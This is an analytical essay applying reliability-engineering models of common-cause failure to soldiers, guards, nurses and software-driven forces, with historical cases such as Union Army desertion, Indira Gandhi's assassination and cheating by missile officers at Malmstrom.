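Equipment data suggest that the plain threshold model underestimates the chance of very large losses. Mankamo found that the model's two parameters were enough for small groups but not for large ones, and added a second, rarer and more extreme load. Engineers have applied the extended model to groups of up to about 160 control rods. In an example with ten valves at a Finnish plant, the extreme load accounts for less than a tenth of each valve's failures but about 96% of the chance that all ten fail. Mankamo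 reports that every real group with enough data has shown such an extreme load component.

That 96% estimate is shaky because it rests on 34 tests and the analysts counted the failure of all ten valves as only 0.05 of an event. Still, the same problem occurs in banking. Frey and McNeil report that replacing the normal distribution with one in which extremes occur together more often produces many more simultaneous defaults, even with the hidden correlations unchanged. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (2024) likewise notes that the normal version cannot reproduce the clustering of extreme outcomes.

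### Two invented forces

A comparison of people with software needs more detail than one correlation for each. Let cause i make a member fail with probability p_i, and let β_i be the share of those failures that come from the cause striking the whole force. If the causes are rare and separate, then

p = Σ p_i and β = Σ p_i β_i / p

The table applies this to two forces of 1,000 members each. Every probability and β in it is an assumption, chosen so that both averages come to 0.01. Nobody has measured these values for a force, and the measured correlations between AI agents, discussed under copies and versions of software, come from other tasks.

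| Force and cause | Assumed p_i | Assumed β_i | Chance that the whole force fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human: illness and inattention | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000004 |
| Human: flaws in training | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Human: misunderstood orders | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| Human: fear | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Human: grievance | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Software-driven: worn or broken hardware | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
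| Software-driven: software fault | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.0024 |
| Software-driven: jammed or false commands | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |

The human force has an overall β of about 0.016 and an effective number of about 58, and it fails completely about once in 6,100 demands. The software-driven force has a β of 0.39 and an effective number of about 2.5, and it fails completely about once in 254 demands. On an ordinary demand, however, the software-driven force loses about six members and the human force about ten, so everyday records would favor the software-driven force despite its higher risk of complete failure.

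This result follows directly from the β column. If the army stopped paying its soldiers, grievance might rise to p = 0.005 with a β of 0.8, and the human force would then be as likely to fail completely as the software-driven one. The result depends most on the β values of the two or three most widely shared causes. A tenfold error in the β for illness would hardly change it.

It is also pessimistic to assume that a shared cause makes every human fail. Suppose instead that each shared cause in the human force makes each person fail with a 30% probability. To produce the same number of failures, these causes must occur more than three times as often, about once in 1,800 demands, and each makes about 300 people fail. The human force now almost never loses half its members, but it loses at least 200 of them more often than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many members the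 force can spare.

### Refusal as a safeguard

Suppose that a ruler orders 1,000 guards to fire on a crowd, and that the order fails only if at least 20% of them refuse. The table below gives the chance that enough guards refuse. The 20% threshold and the refusal rates in the table are assumptions.

| Average refusal rate | Independent refusals | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | Fully shared refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
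| 10% | Almost 0 | 14% | 10% |
| 30% | Almost 100% | 72% | 30% |

If 10% refuse on average and each person decides independently, about 100 refuse every time, and the chance of reaching the 200 needed to stop the order is around 3 in 10²¹. If all members always make the same decision, they stop the order one time in ten. In a fleet of identical drones, this could happen if the designers built in a refusal that is triggered by one unlawful order in ten. If the average is 30%, the ranking reverses, because independent refusals stop the order practically every time, while members who all make the same decision obey it 70% of the time.

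So correlation helps a safeguard when the average refusal rate is too low to stop an order, and harms it when the average is high enough. Even in the first case, more correlation isn't always better. A ρ of 0.1 stops 14% of orders, while full correlation stops only 10%, because when all 1,000 members refuse together, 800 of the refusals are unneeded. With an average of 10%, the best possible pattern would be for exactly 200 members to refuse half the time, which would stop half the orders.

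The same arithmetic applies to a lawful order to defend a city, except that the percentages then measure the chance that the defence collapses. A designer who wants soldiers or machines to refuse massacres and obey all other orders has to make the average refusal rate depend on the order, which no choice of ρ can do.

### Where the analogy with equipment breaks

These models leave out how soldiers react to one another. The beta-binomial model can still fit the outcome, so a good fit doesn't show whether soldiers influenced each other. The rising chances of 10.9%, 19% and so on could come from a hidden condition that was there from the start, with each failure only revealing it, or from persuasion, in which each deserter makes the next desertion more likely. Pólya's urn shows that both processes can produce exactly the same distribution of totals.

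A commander would want to know whether soldiers were deserting because others had persuaded them or because they hadn't been paid, since keeping units apart would slow the persuasion but do nothing about unpaid wages. The commander might be able to tell from the order and timing of the desertions, but not from the total number.

Outside opponents, like conspirators, can choose when to act. In the beta-binomial example with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, an attacker who arrives on a random night has a 2.6% chance of finding more than 100 of the 1,000 members out of action. If the attacker can observe the force for 100 nights and strike on the worst, and conditions vary independently from night to night, that chance rises to 93%. The chance of finding more than 200 members out of action rises from 0.6% to 45%. Waiting would gain the attacker very little if sentries fell asleep independently of one another,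 since even the worst of 100 nights would probably have only about 20 asleep.

If a drone's software fails only on an input that occurs once in a million ordinary missions, an engineer would estimate a very small failure probability p. But an enemy who discovers that input and can transmit it to the whole fleet can trigger the failure whenever it is useful. The relevant probability is then the chance that the enemy finds the flaw, which cannot be estimated by counting past failures on ordinary missions.

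## How one human error makes another more likely

Estimating a β or a ρ for soldiers requires data on people rather than pumps. The closest attempts come from human reliability analysis, the part of risk assessment that estimates how often people make mistakes. Most of its analysts study nuclear power stations. They list what operators must do in an accident, give each task a probability of error, and judge how much an error in one task raises the chance of an error in a later one. They call this effect dependence.

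Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of failing to open each of two valves. Both stay shut one time in 10,000 if the errors are independent, but one time in 100 if an operator who misses one always misses the other. The example comes from the 1980 draft of Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, published in final form in 1983. Both men had analysed weapon operations as well as reactors, so their method comes partly from military work.

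### Five levels of dependence

The method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The table gives the chance of an error in the second task after an error in the first, where k is the chance of an error in the second task if the first does not affect it.

| Level of dependence | Formula | k = 0.01 | k = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.051 |
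| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one:

P(second error, given the first) = a + (1 − a)k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which THERP sets at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When the two errors have the same overall probability, a equals the pairwise correlation ρ. Even THERP's "low" level therefore has a large effect in a large force. If every pair had a correlation of 1/20, the effective number would be at most 20, however large the force. The limit is 7 at the moderate level and 2 at the high level.

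Analysts choose a level by answering a list of questions. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from the American power industry's research institute, describes the most widely used version. Analysts consider whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the same cues prompt both, how close together the tasks come, and how much stress the crew is under.

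The weights came from judgement. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that much of their handbook did too, and wrote that "we hope that others will verify our speculations". EPRI calls the basis for the weights "obscure". According to Yang and Park, the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

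The formulas can also produce results that contradict the error rates put into them. Suppose that guards misread the password list on 2% of occasions and fail to challenge a stranger on 0.1%. Even if every failure to challenge followed a misreading, only 5% of misreadings could lead to one (0.1/2). At high dependence, THERP puts this figure at about 50%, which would mean that guards fail to challenge strangers on at least 1% of occasions, ten times the stated rate. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) identified this limit, which is sound, although the paper's own worked comparison mixes up joint and conditional probabilities. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by taking k to be the error rate when nothing has gone wrong beforehand. But ordinary records give an overall rate, which also includes occasions when something has already gone wrong.

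Herberger and Boring also point out that THERP has no formula for cases where one error makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who has just failed to start one pump may take more care with the second.

### Experiments with student operators

Yang and Park set out to replace the judged weights with measured ones. If n people get the first task wrong and m of them also get the second wrong, the estimate is

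a = (m/n − k)/(1 − k)

with anything below zero counted as zero. They applied this to students who were bringing a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Professional operators had also used the simulator, but they made too few errors to analyse.

For the eight pairs of tasks in Yang and Park's worked example, the estimated chances of a second error after a first are 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 53%, 53%, 100% and 100%. They conclude that one fixed level can't describe dependence between human actions. That may be true, but the example has too little data to show it. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. One of the 100% estimates comes from a single student, who got one step wrong and then the next (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 100%). The 20% estimate comes from five students who made the first error, one of whom also made the second (0.5% to 72%). The lowest and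 highest estimates are therefore compatible with the same true value.

The baseline error rate, k, is also unknown, a problem that extends well beyond this experiment. Yang and Park assumed it was 0.001, a standard value from another method, because any error rate measured in the experiment might already include the effects of earlier errors. But a third of the students got step 8.4 of the startup procedure wrong. Using that rate as the baseline lowers the estimated dependence of step 8.4 on an earlier step from 53% to 30%. The observed rate is probably too high, for the reason Yang and Park give, but 0.001 looks far too low for students.

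Yang and Park also looked for features associated with stronger dependence. Their estimates of dependence were about 26 percentage points lower when the two tasks used different areas of the screen, as an engineer looking for coupling factors would expect. They were 28 points higher when the tasks called for different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that diagnosing a problem and acting on it may be two phases of one job, so that a wrong diagnosis spoils both.

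An earlier experiment followed students through repeated trials of an emergency in which a reactor loses its feedwater. Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies*, found that an error in the first trial made an error four times as likely in the second and six times as likely in the third. But they found no significant correlation between success on one step of the procedure and an error on the next.

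If each error triggered the next, the effect should be strongest immediately. The pattern looks more like what would happen if some students were worse at the task than others, because a modest difference in skill hardly shows from one step to the next but adds up over a whole trial. Ulrich and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that errors lead to further errors later on, and their data can't rule that out. As with Pólya's urn, the same results could come from errors causing more errors or from a hidden condition, in this case skill.

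Ulrich and colleagues suggest that a multiplier might be more credible than THERP's weights. The choice matters most for rare errors. Suppose a guard makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 occasions. After an earlier error, a multiplier of four raises the chance of that mistake to 0.4%, while THERP's low dependence level raises it to 5.1%.

### What the first error changes

A THERP analyst can assign a level of dependence without ever saying what the first error did to make the second more likely. The NRC's newer method makes the analyst say it. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, start from five things that two tasks may share: a function or system, a period of time, personnel, a location or a procedure. For each one that applies, the analyst asks whether failing the first task would leave people with a wrong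 picture of the situation, worse conditions or fewer resources for the second. Each such effect has a value, and the values combine as

P = 1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

where P₂ is the chance of the second error on its own and each d is the value of one effect.

Suppose that a guardroom crew dismisses a real alarm as false and must soon decide whether to lock the armoury, a decision it would normally get wrong 1% of the time. The first error adds three further chances of getting it wrong: 5% because the crew is now biased towards thinking that nothing is happening, 1% because the lost minutes leave it only two to three times as long as it needs, and 0.2% because the ignored alarm is still sounding. Combined with the normal 1%, these make the chance of a second error 7.1%. Most of the increase comes from the crew's mistaken belief, which would contribute 30% instead of 5% if the dismissed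 alarm had left the crew with a completely wrong picture. These values describe nuclear control rooms, and using them for a guardroom assumes that guards under attack lose track of events about as easily as reactor operators do.

The method treats a crew much like a single person. Kichline and colleagues warn of groupthink, in which people who train and work together come to share a wrong belief. They cite the operators at Three Mile Island, who did not add water to the reactor because they didn't think it needed any. Extra people reduce the calculated dependence only if they are in a position to question the crew's view.

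Under IDHEAS-DEP, conditions that would have existed without the first error also don't count as dependence. Fog that hides an intruder from two sentries is therefore excluded, because the first sentry's mistake didn't cause it. This makes sense when the analyst is studying one accident and already knows the conditions. But a commander estimating the average risk over a winter doesn't know which nights will be foggy, and leaving out the fog would badly understate how often sentries fail together.

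*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) models two kinds of link between human errors and calculates them separately. In one, the first error worsens conditions for the second. In the other, both errors have a common cause, such as a confusing procedure, and the first error is only evidence that the cause is present.

Suppose that 4% of a garrison's written orders are muddled, and that a guard misreads 20% of muddled orders but only 0.2% of clear ones. Each guard then misreads about 1% of orders overall. If one guard has misread today's order, there is an 81% chance that it is muddled, and the chance that a second guard misreads it rises to 16%. That is about the level THERP gives for moderate dependence, although the two guards may never have met. Rewriting the order would help both guards, while retraining the first would not help the second.

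### From chains of errors to a shared mistake

Pairwise rules work poorly for large groups. Suppose that 100 sentries each have a 1% chance of error and that each has THERP's high level of dependence on the one before. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.01 × 0.505⁹⁹, or about 4 in 10³². A beta factor of only 0.01 gives 1 in 10,000. The pairwise result is far smaller because the error must pass from each sentry to the next, with about a 50% chance each time, whereas a shared cause affects all of them at once.

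Analysts of control rooms meet a milder form of this problem when an accident involves three or four human errors, because multiplying the errors' probabilities can give an implausibly small result. The NRC suggested a floor of about 10⁻⁵ for the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence. It reasoned that an analyst can hardly rule out every cause missing from the model, including "random events such as even a heart attack".

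EPRI describes such a floor as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of. It proposed 10⁻⁵ for errors with low dependence, 10⁻⁶ for very low dependence, and no floor if the errors concern different safety functions and are separated by both time and a successful action by the crew. Of the six power companies that replied to its survey, three applied no floor to combinations of errors, and the others used values from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. EPRI concedes that no floor rests on objective evidence. It also warns that in a plant with many backup systems, the floor can become one of the largest contributors to the calculated risk, even though it doesn't identify anything to fix.

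If sentries each fail 1% of the time, a floor of 10⁻⁵ on the probability that they all fail together would give credit for a third sentry but not for a fourth. For a nightly watch, that floor means one failure in about 270 years. The exact value isn't justified outside a control room, and one heart attack won't disable 100 sentries. But the case for some floor is stronger for larger groups, because if failures are treated as independent, the calculated probability is 10⁻⁶ for three sentries and 10⁻²⁰⁰ for 100, which is much harder to believe.

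EPRI's 2010 report also suggested treating dependent human errors more like common-cause failures. The institute has since built a method that does so, and *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version from 2025. One motive was to reduce the work required by the older procedure, which could produce tens of thousands of combinations of errors and assumed that the errors in each were fully dependent unless somebody justified a lower level.

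The new method groups tasks that serve the same purpose or rely on the same support system. The analyst then writes a short account of one misunderstanding that would make every task in the group fail, and adds it to the model as a single event. If the tasks' probabilities of failing through faulty thinking are within about a factor of ten of each other, the analyst gives the shared event the lowest of those probabilities. Otherwise, the analyst estimates a separate probability for it.

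Suppose guards have to shut a gate, wake the reserve and call headquarters, and they misjudge the need for these actions 0.2%, 0.4% and 1% of the time, respectively. The rule would give the shared event a probability of 0.2%. This is the highest possible value, since all three misjudgements can't happen together more often than the rarest of them happens. The rule therefore assumes as much overlap as probability allows, and it avoids the contradiction that Herberger and Boring found in THERP.

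A crew that misunderstands the situation and works on the wrong problem could fail at almost any group of tasks. If nothing else seems to link the tasks, Thornsbury and colleagues recommend giving this a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ when there is less than an hour to recover and 5 × 10⁻⁵ when there is longer, because fresh people then have time to arrive. They still set a minimum probability to account for dependencies that the analyst missed. In April 2026, reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for better documentation of its technical basis, especially of how analysts identify the groups.

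### When a second person checks

Most of this work concerns one person or one crew doing several things in a row. How much a two-person rule helps depends on a separate question, whether two people will make the same mistake. In an example from Swain and Guttmann, a technician forgets to reconnect a backup generator 1% of the time and an inspector misses the mistake 10% of the time, so the generator stays disconnected one time in 1,000. Both rates are assumed, and the 10% could be far too low if the inspector tends to trust the technician.

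Some evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 ordering or preparation errors that a double-check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but missed it. In the other 15, the check didn't cover that step.

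If the second nurse had missed each error independently 10% of the time, the probability of 29 misses in a row would have been 10⁻²⁹. The true miss rate may be lower than this record implies, because the observers may not have counted slips that somebody caught as medication errors. The 14 cases still show that two trained people can look at the same mistake and both accept it.

Staff often skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% checked any other item. The main obstacles listed in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, include interruptions, high workload, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. The review also distinguishes an independent check, in which the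 second nurse works out the answer alone, from a "primed" one, in which the nurses confirm it together. A signature on a form doesn't show which kind took place.

The evidence on whether double-checking reduces errors is mixed:

- *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* credits double-checking with a 30% lower risk of missed doses. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers do better than one. Most of the comparisons in that review had not established whether the checks were independent.
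- *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no double-check at all did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. If checking had been the only difference between the units, those without it should have done worst. Some units may simply report more of their errors.
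- *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey in Ethiopia, found about 3.5 times the risk of error among anaesthetists who did not always double-check their drugs. The errors are self-reported, and the question appears to cover people who check their own work.

A check that removes 30% of errors lowers a 1% error rate to 0.7%, while the inspector in Swain and Guttmann's example lowers it to 0.1%. The hospital studies are too weak to establish a figure, but they give little support for assuming that a second person catches nine mistakes in ten.

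### Sentries, crews and operators

These methods fit some military jobs better than others. A drone crew at a ground station is much like a control-room crew, since a few people share screens, procedures and a running conversation. The questions in IDHEAS-DEP therefore apply to it almost unchanged, although somebody would have to measure the values again. Counting the crew as one member would also be safer when estimating how often it misreads a situation, because one person's stated belief can soon become everybody's.

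Sentries at separate posts are less like a control-room crew because they can't easily talk each other into a mistake. One who falls asleep may not affect a neighbour who can't see him. Their errors are more likely to coincide because of something they share, such as a muddled order or a double shift. EPRI's newer method suits them better than a chain of THERP levels, because the analyst looks for one story that would explain why they all failed.

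Checks between guards probably suffer from the same weakness as checks between nurses. If a corporal reads out a visitor's name and asks the private to confirm that it is on the list, the private knows which answer the corporal expects. If the private instead looks up the name alone and reports first, the check is closer to independent. The hospital studies assume that both people are trying to check correctly, but guards may shirk because each counts on the other, or they may agree to let somebody through.

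Kichline and colleagues, like the EPRI method, treat events such as an intervening success or a change of crew as breaking the link between errors. A relief guard who arrives after a dismissed alarm hasn't spent the past hour believing that nothing is wrong, so changing the guard can correct a mistaken belief. It won't correct a wrong password list, because the relief will use the same list.

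## How loyalty fails together in human forces

Requiring two guards to act together relies on the second guard wanting to stop the first from doing wrong. If guards can be disloyal, adding more of them may make a site less safe. Sagan (2004) argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* after the September 11, 2001, attacks, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. He worried that one of the extra guards might be working for the enemy, that all the guards might work less hard, and that managers who felt safer would take bigger risks.

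### An insider among the guards

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan retells Sagan's comparison of guards to aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop but more likely that at least one catches fire, and one fire can bring down the aircraft.

Suppose that each guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, independently of the others, and a 1% chance of being an insider who can defeat the whole system. (Both numbers are invented.) An attack then succeeds 26% of the time against one guard, 8% against two and 4.3% against four, the lowest rate for any number of guards. With ten guards it succeeds 9.6% of the time, because there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of them is an insider.

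The beta-factor model can't produce this result because its minimum risk stays constant as the force grows. If one insider can defeat everyone else, the minimum risk rises with each new guard.

Guards often turn up among known insiders. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. That figure depends partly on how many guards those sites employed and what they had access to, so it doesn't mean that guards are less honest than other staff.

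### How much do guards shirk?

When guards shirk, each one's chance of failing rises as others join, which the engineers' models don't allow for.

In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard is 0% effective, and so is the whole force. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this collapse comes from subtracting. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness never drops to zero, and if the multiplier is 0.95, the force quickly becomes almost perfect as guards are added. The table gives the probability that at least one guard does the job, which is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ for n guards, each effective with probability e.

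| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 0% | 18% | Over 99% |

Bunn considered multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the rest useless. But his graph stopped at 15 guards. In the 0.85 version, a force of 30 fails four times out of five, which is nearly as hard to reconcile with the use of large guard forces as Sagan's version is. Their use instead supports a multiplier close to 1.

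All these curves also assume that guards fail independently once their effectiveness is set. With a multiplier of 0.95, each of five guards fails 39% of the time, and all five fail together 0.9% of the time. If a tenth of each guard's failures came from a cause that disables all five guards (β = 0.1), they would all fail together about 4.5% of the time.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derived how much guards shirk from their incentives instead of assuming a rate. Each guard weighs the effort of watching carefully against a punishment that all of them receive if an error gets through. As the team grows, each guard takes less care, and whether the team as a whole improves depends on how steeply the effort rises with care. In one simple case, the effort is proportional to log(1/q), where q is a guard's chance of missing an error, and the loss of care exactly cancels the benefit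 of adding guards. If one guard working alone would miss 1% of errors, two guards would each miss 10% and four would each miss 32%, so the team would miss 1% whatever its size.

Bunn also described effects in the opposite direction. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they were outgunned, and that they expected their colleagues to run too. Reinforcements might change all their minds at once. On the other hand, a plant that hires quickly may check backgrounds less thoroughly and shorten training, so that, like parts from a bad batch, all the guards hired together share the same weakness.

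No public data existed on how strong any of these effects were, so Bunn suggested measuring them in mock attacks in which both sides carry laser weapons. Such tests are also vulnerable to common-cause failure. Bunn and Sagan report that at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, the security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target. Several participants said defenders had also disabled the sensors that recorded hits on them. The guard force received scores of "outstanding" until 2003.

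### One traitor in five, or four in twenty

Bunn's best argument for larger forces is that they are less vulnerable to a disloyal member. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble. With 20 guards, one traitor should make little difference.

How much safer the larger force is depends on whether guards turn independently. Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal and the site falls if at least a fifth of its guards are, meaning one in the small force or four in the large one. If guards turn independently, the larger force cuts the risk from 4.9% to 0.004%, more than a thousandfold. With a pairwise correlation of 0.1, in the beta-binomial model described earlier, it cuts the risk only from 4.1% to 1.3%, about threefold.

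Larger forces also have enough people to post guards in pairs. Bunn notes that the United States requires two people to handle nuclear weapons, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards used a three-person rule. With the same 1% chance of disloyalty, both guards are disloyal in 1 of every 10,000 pairs if their loyalties are independent, and in about 11 if the correlation is 0.1.

Coercion can defeat such a rule even when both people are loyal. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004, the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Bunn and Sagan write that robbers kidnapped the families of two managers and got away with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. If both men acted under threat, their shared situation caused the joint failure, and more trustworthy managers would not have prevented it.

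Conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in the database of thefts and other crimes. If each conspiracy had only two members and every other crime had one insider, then 20 of every 110 offenders had a partner, which gives a rough β of 18%. Among the nuclear pumps discussed earlier, only about one failure event in 90 involved more than one pump. The comparison is loose because the database covers only crimes that were committed and discovered, and some crimes need two people. Even so, security planners seem to underrate conspiracies. In a survey of nuclear security experts that Bunn and Sagan cite, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none rated a group of insiders that way.

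### A simulation of Sagan's argument

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three of Sagan's effects and found support for two. His model starts with eight guards at sites that need ten, and managers who keep hiring until they feel secure. If nothing else changes, hiring closes the gap. If guards become too numerous for their supervisors to watch, infiltrators get in and strengthen the attackers, and security falls before it reaches the target. Shirking wastes guards and makes infiltration more damaging, but doesn't cause a lasting fall by itself. Overcompensation, Sagan's term for managers taking bigger risks, doesn't cause a fall either. It leads managers to open new facilities until they have just enough guards, leaving none in reserve when an infiltrator appears.

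Much of this comes from the assumptions in the conference version. Its equations assume that supervisors can watch ten guards, and that each guard's chance of being an infiltrator rises from 0.1% with 11 guards to 1% with 12, a jump no one has measured in a real guard force. Because infiltrators greatly increase the attackers' power in the model, hiring the twelfth guard eventually raises the strength the sites need from about 11 guards to 22.

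Under Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions about shirking, 12 guards do the work of 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do what ten diligent guards did. Managers who stopped at 12 would therefore be worse off than with ten, much as Sagan feared, though they could make up the loss by continuing to hire.

In the simulation, security stays close to the target if managers add supervision as fast as they add guards. So the model is a reasonable basis for watching the ratio of guards to supervisors, but not for estimating the ratio at which the danger begins.

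### Two bodyguards with one grievance

The assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi is Bunn and Sagan's main example of a danger that people saw in advance. In June 1984, Indian forces moved against Sikh separatists occupying the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After death threats against Gandhi and her family, her security service brought in extra personnel, and officials suggested keeping Sikh bodyguards on the outer perimeter of her compound. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. On October 31, two Sikh guards who had conspired together killed her. One was a long-serving favourite and the other had recently joined the guard.

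In engineering terms, the root cause was anger at the operation, and the coupling factor was membership of the community it had angered. Gandhi's officials had identified the coupling factor before the murder, but they could not have known how strong it was, and its strength cannot be worked out from the murder alone. Estimating it would require counting the Sikh guards who had the same reason for anger but stayed loyal. The appropriate response would be different if two out of three guards acted on that anger than if two out of 300 did.

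The officials' proposal would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. A milder rule would have barred two guards with the same likely grievance from being posted together. That would have made a conspiracy harder, but it would have stopped a lone assassin only if the other guard had reacted in time. It would also still have required sorting the guards by religion, which Gandhi objected to.

### Deserters in the Union Army

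Measuring correlation requires many groups and a count of how many members of each failed and how many didn't. The American Civil War provides both. Costa and Kahn's *Cowards and Heroes* (2003) studies Union Army soldiers, whose companies had about 100 men each, usually from one area. Their 2001 working paper covers 303 companies and about 31,850 men, of whom 3,289 (10.3%) deserted.

An average company therefore had about 105 men and 11 deserters. If men had deserted independently and with equal probability, the standard deviation in deserters per company would have been about three, and nearly every company would have had between two and 20.

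Desertion rates varied widely from state to state. Costa and Kahn's figures imply that about 25% of roughly 880 men from New Jersey deserted, compared with 2.4% of nearly 1,400 from Iowa. Across all the states, the differences correspond to a correlation in desertion of roughly 0.03 between two soldiers from the same state.

The paper's standard errors allow a rough estimate of the correlation between soldiers in the same company. Costa and Kahn calculated them twice, first treating all soldiers as independent and then allowing for similarity within companies. The second calculation gave standard errors 2.4 to 3 times as large for company characteristics, such as how mixed the members' occupations were. A correlation of ρ within groups of N multiplies the variance by about 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so with N = 105 the increase implies a ρ of about 0.05 to 0.08.

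If one man in a company deserted, the chance that another man in it also deserted rises from 10% to between 15% and 17%. This small correlation reduces the effective number of independent men in a company of 105 to between 11 and 17. It also raises the standard deviation to between eight and ten deserters, compared with three if the men deserted independently.

The estimate leaves out clustering explained by measured differences between companies, so the full correlation was probably higher. It also covers whole terms of service, so two men who left a year apart count as failing together. The correlation on one demand, such as a single battle, could be quite different.

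All three sources of joint failure seem to have contributed. Men deserted more when many in their company had died and when the Union was losing battles, both situations that the men shared. Volunteers deserted less than conscripts and paid substitutes, and men from counties that had voted heavily for Lincoln deserted less than others, which suggests a shared disposition. Men were also more likely to desert when more of their company already had. This could reflect mutual influence or a bad captain, and Costa and Kahn did not try to separate the two in their main analysis.

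Costa and Kahn found that Union Army soldiers deserted more when the men in their company varied more in occupation and age. This is their most awkward finding for engineers, who mix suppliers and designs so that one flaw won't reach every part. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of occupations raised the desertion rate by about 25%. Costa and Kahn predict that desertion would have fallen from 9.4% to 4.7% if all the men in each company had had the same occupation, and to 1.6% if they had also shared a birthplace and an age. The second prediction is a long extrapolation, since a company of men all the same age would lie about nine standard deviations from the average company.

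Similar soldiers may have felt more loyal to one another, which would lower the average failure rate, but the same closeness could make them leave together once some decided to go. Costa and Kahn cite a study of North Carolina's soldiers in which companies from a single locality had high desertion rates. In their own results, Irish soldiers deserted less when at least half their company was Irish, but labourers deserted more when they served with many other labourers. Similarity seems to have strengthened a group's existing tendency to stay or desert.

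### Missile officers who shared answers

In early 2014, the US Air Force discovered that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on monthly tests. Investigators came across the evidence on the phones of officers they suspected of drug offences. The general in charge said at a Defense Department briefing (2014) that investigators had implicated 100 officers and cleared nine of them.

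Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79 cases that one inquiry substantiated. Of these officers, 28 sent and received answers, four only sent them, 39 received them (nine after asking), three asked for them but got none, and five knew about the cheating and kept quiet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), the base had roughly 190 launch officers, so about 42% of them took part or stayed silent.

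Investigators found no cheating at the other two missile bases. If each had as many launch officers as Malmstrom, the overall rate across the three bases was about 14%. If officers had offended independently at that rate, Malmstrom would have had about 26 offenders, give or take five, and 79 would have been practically impossible. The estimated correlation between two officers at the same base is about 0.3, several times the figure for Union companies.

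This number is much less reliable than the Civil War one because it rests on only three bases, which investigators did not search equally. They examined phones at Malmstrom, while at the other bases they asked people whether they knew of any cheating, and reporters at the briefing were openly sceptical of the answers. If cheating was equally common at all three bases, the average rate was 42%, the correlation within bases was zero, and the common cause was something the whole missile force shared.

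The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they needed 100% because commanders sometimes based promotions on scores alone. According to the Observer-Reporter, the investigators found that commanders demanded perfection while tacitly condoning rule-bending. This pressure was an obvious candidate for the common cause, since it gave many officers the same motive to bend the rules.

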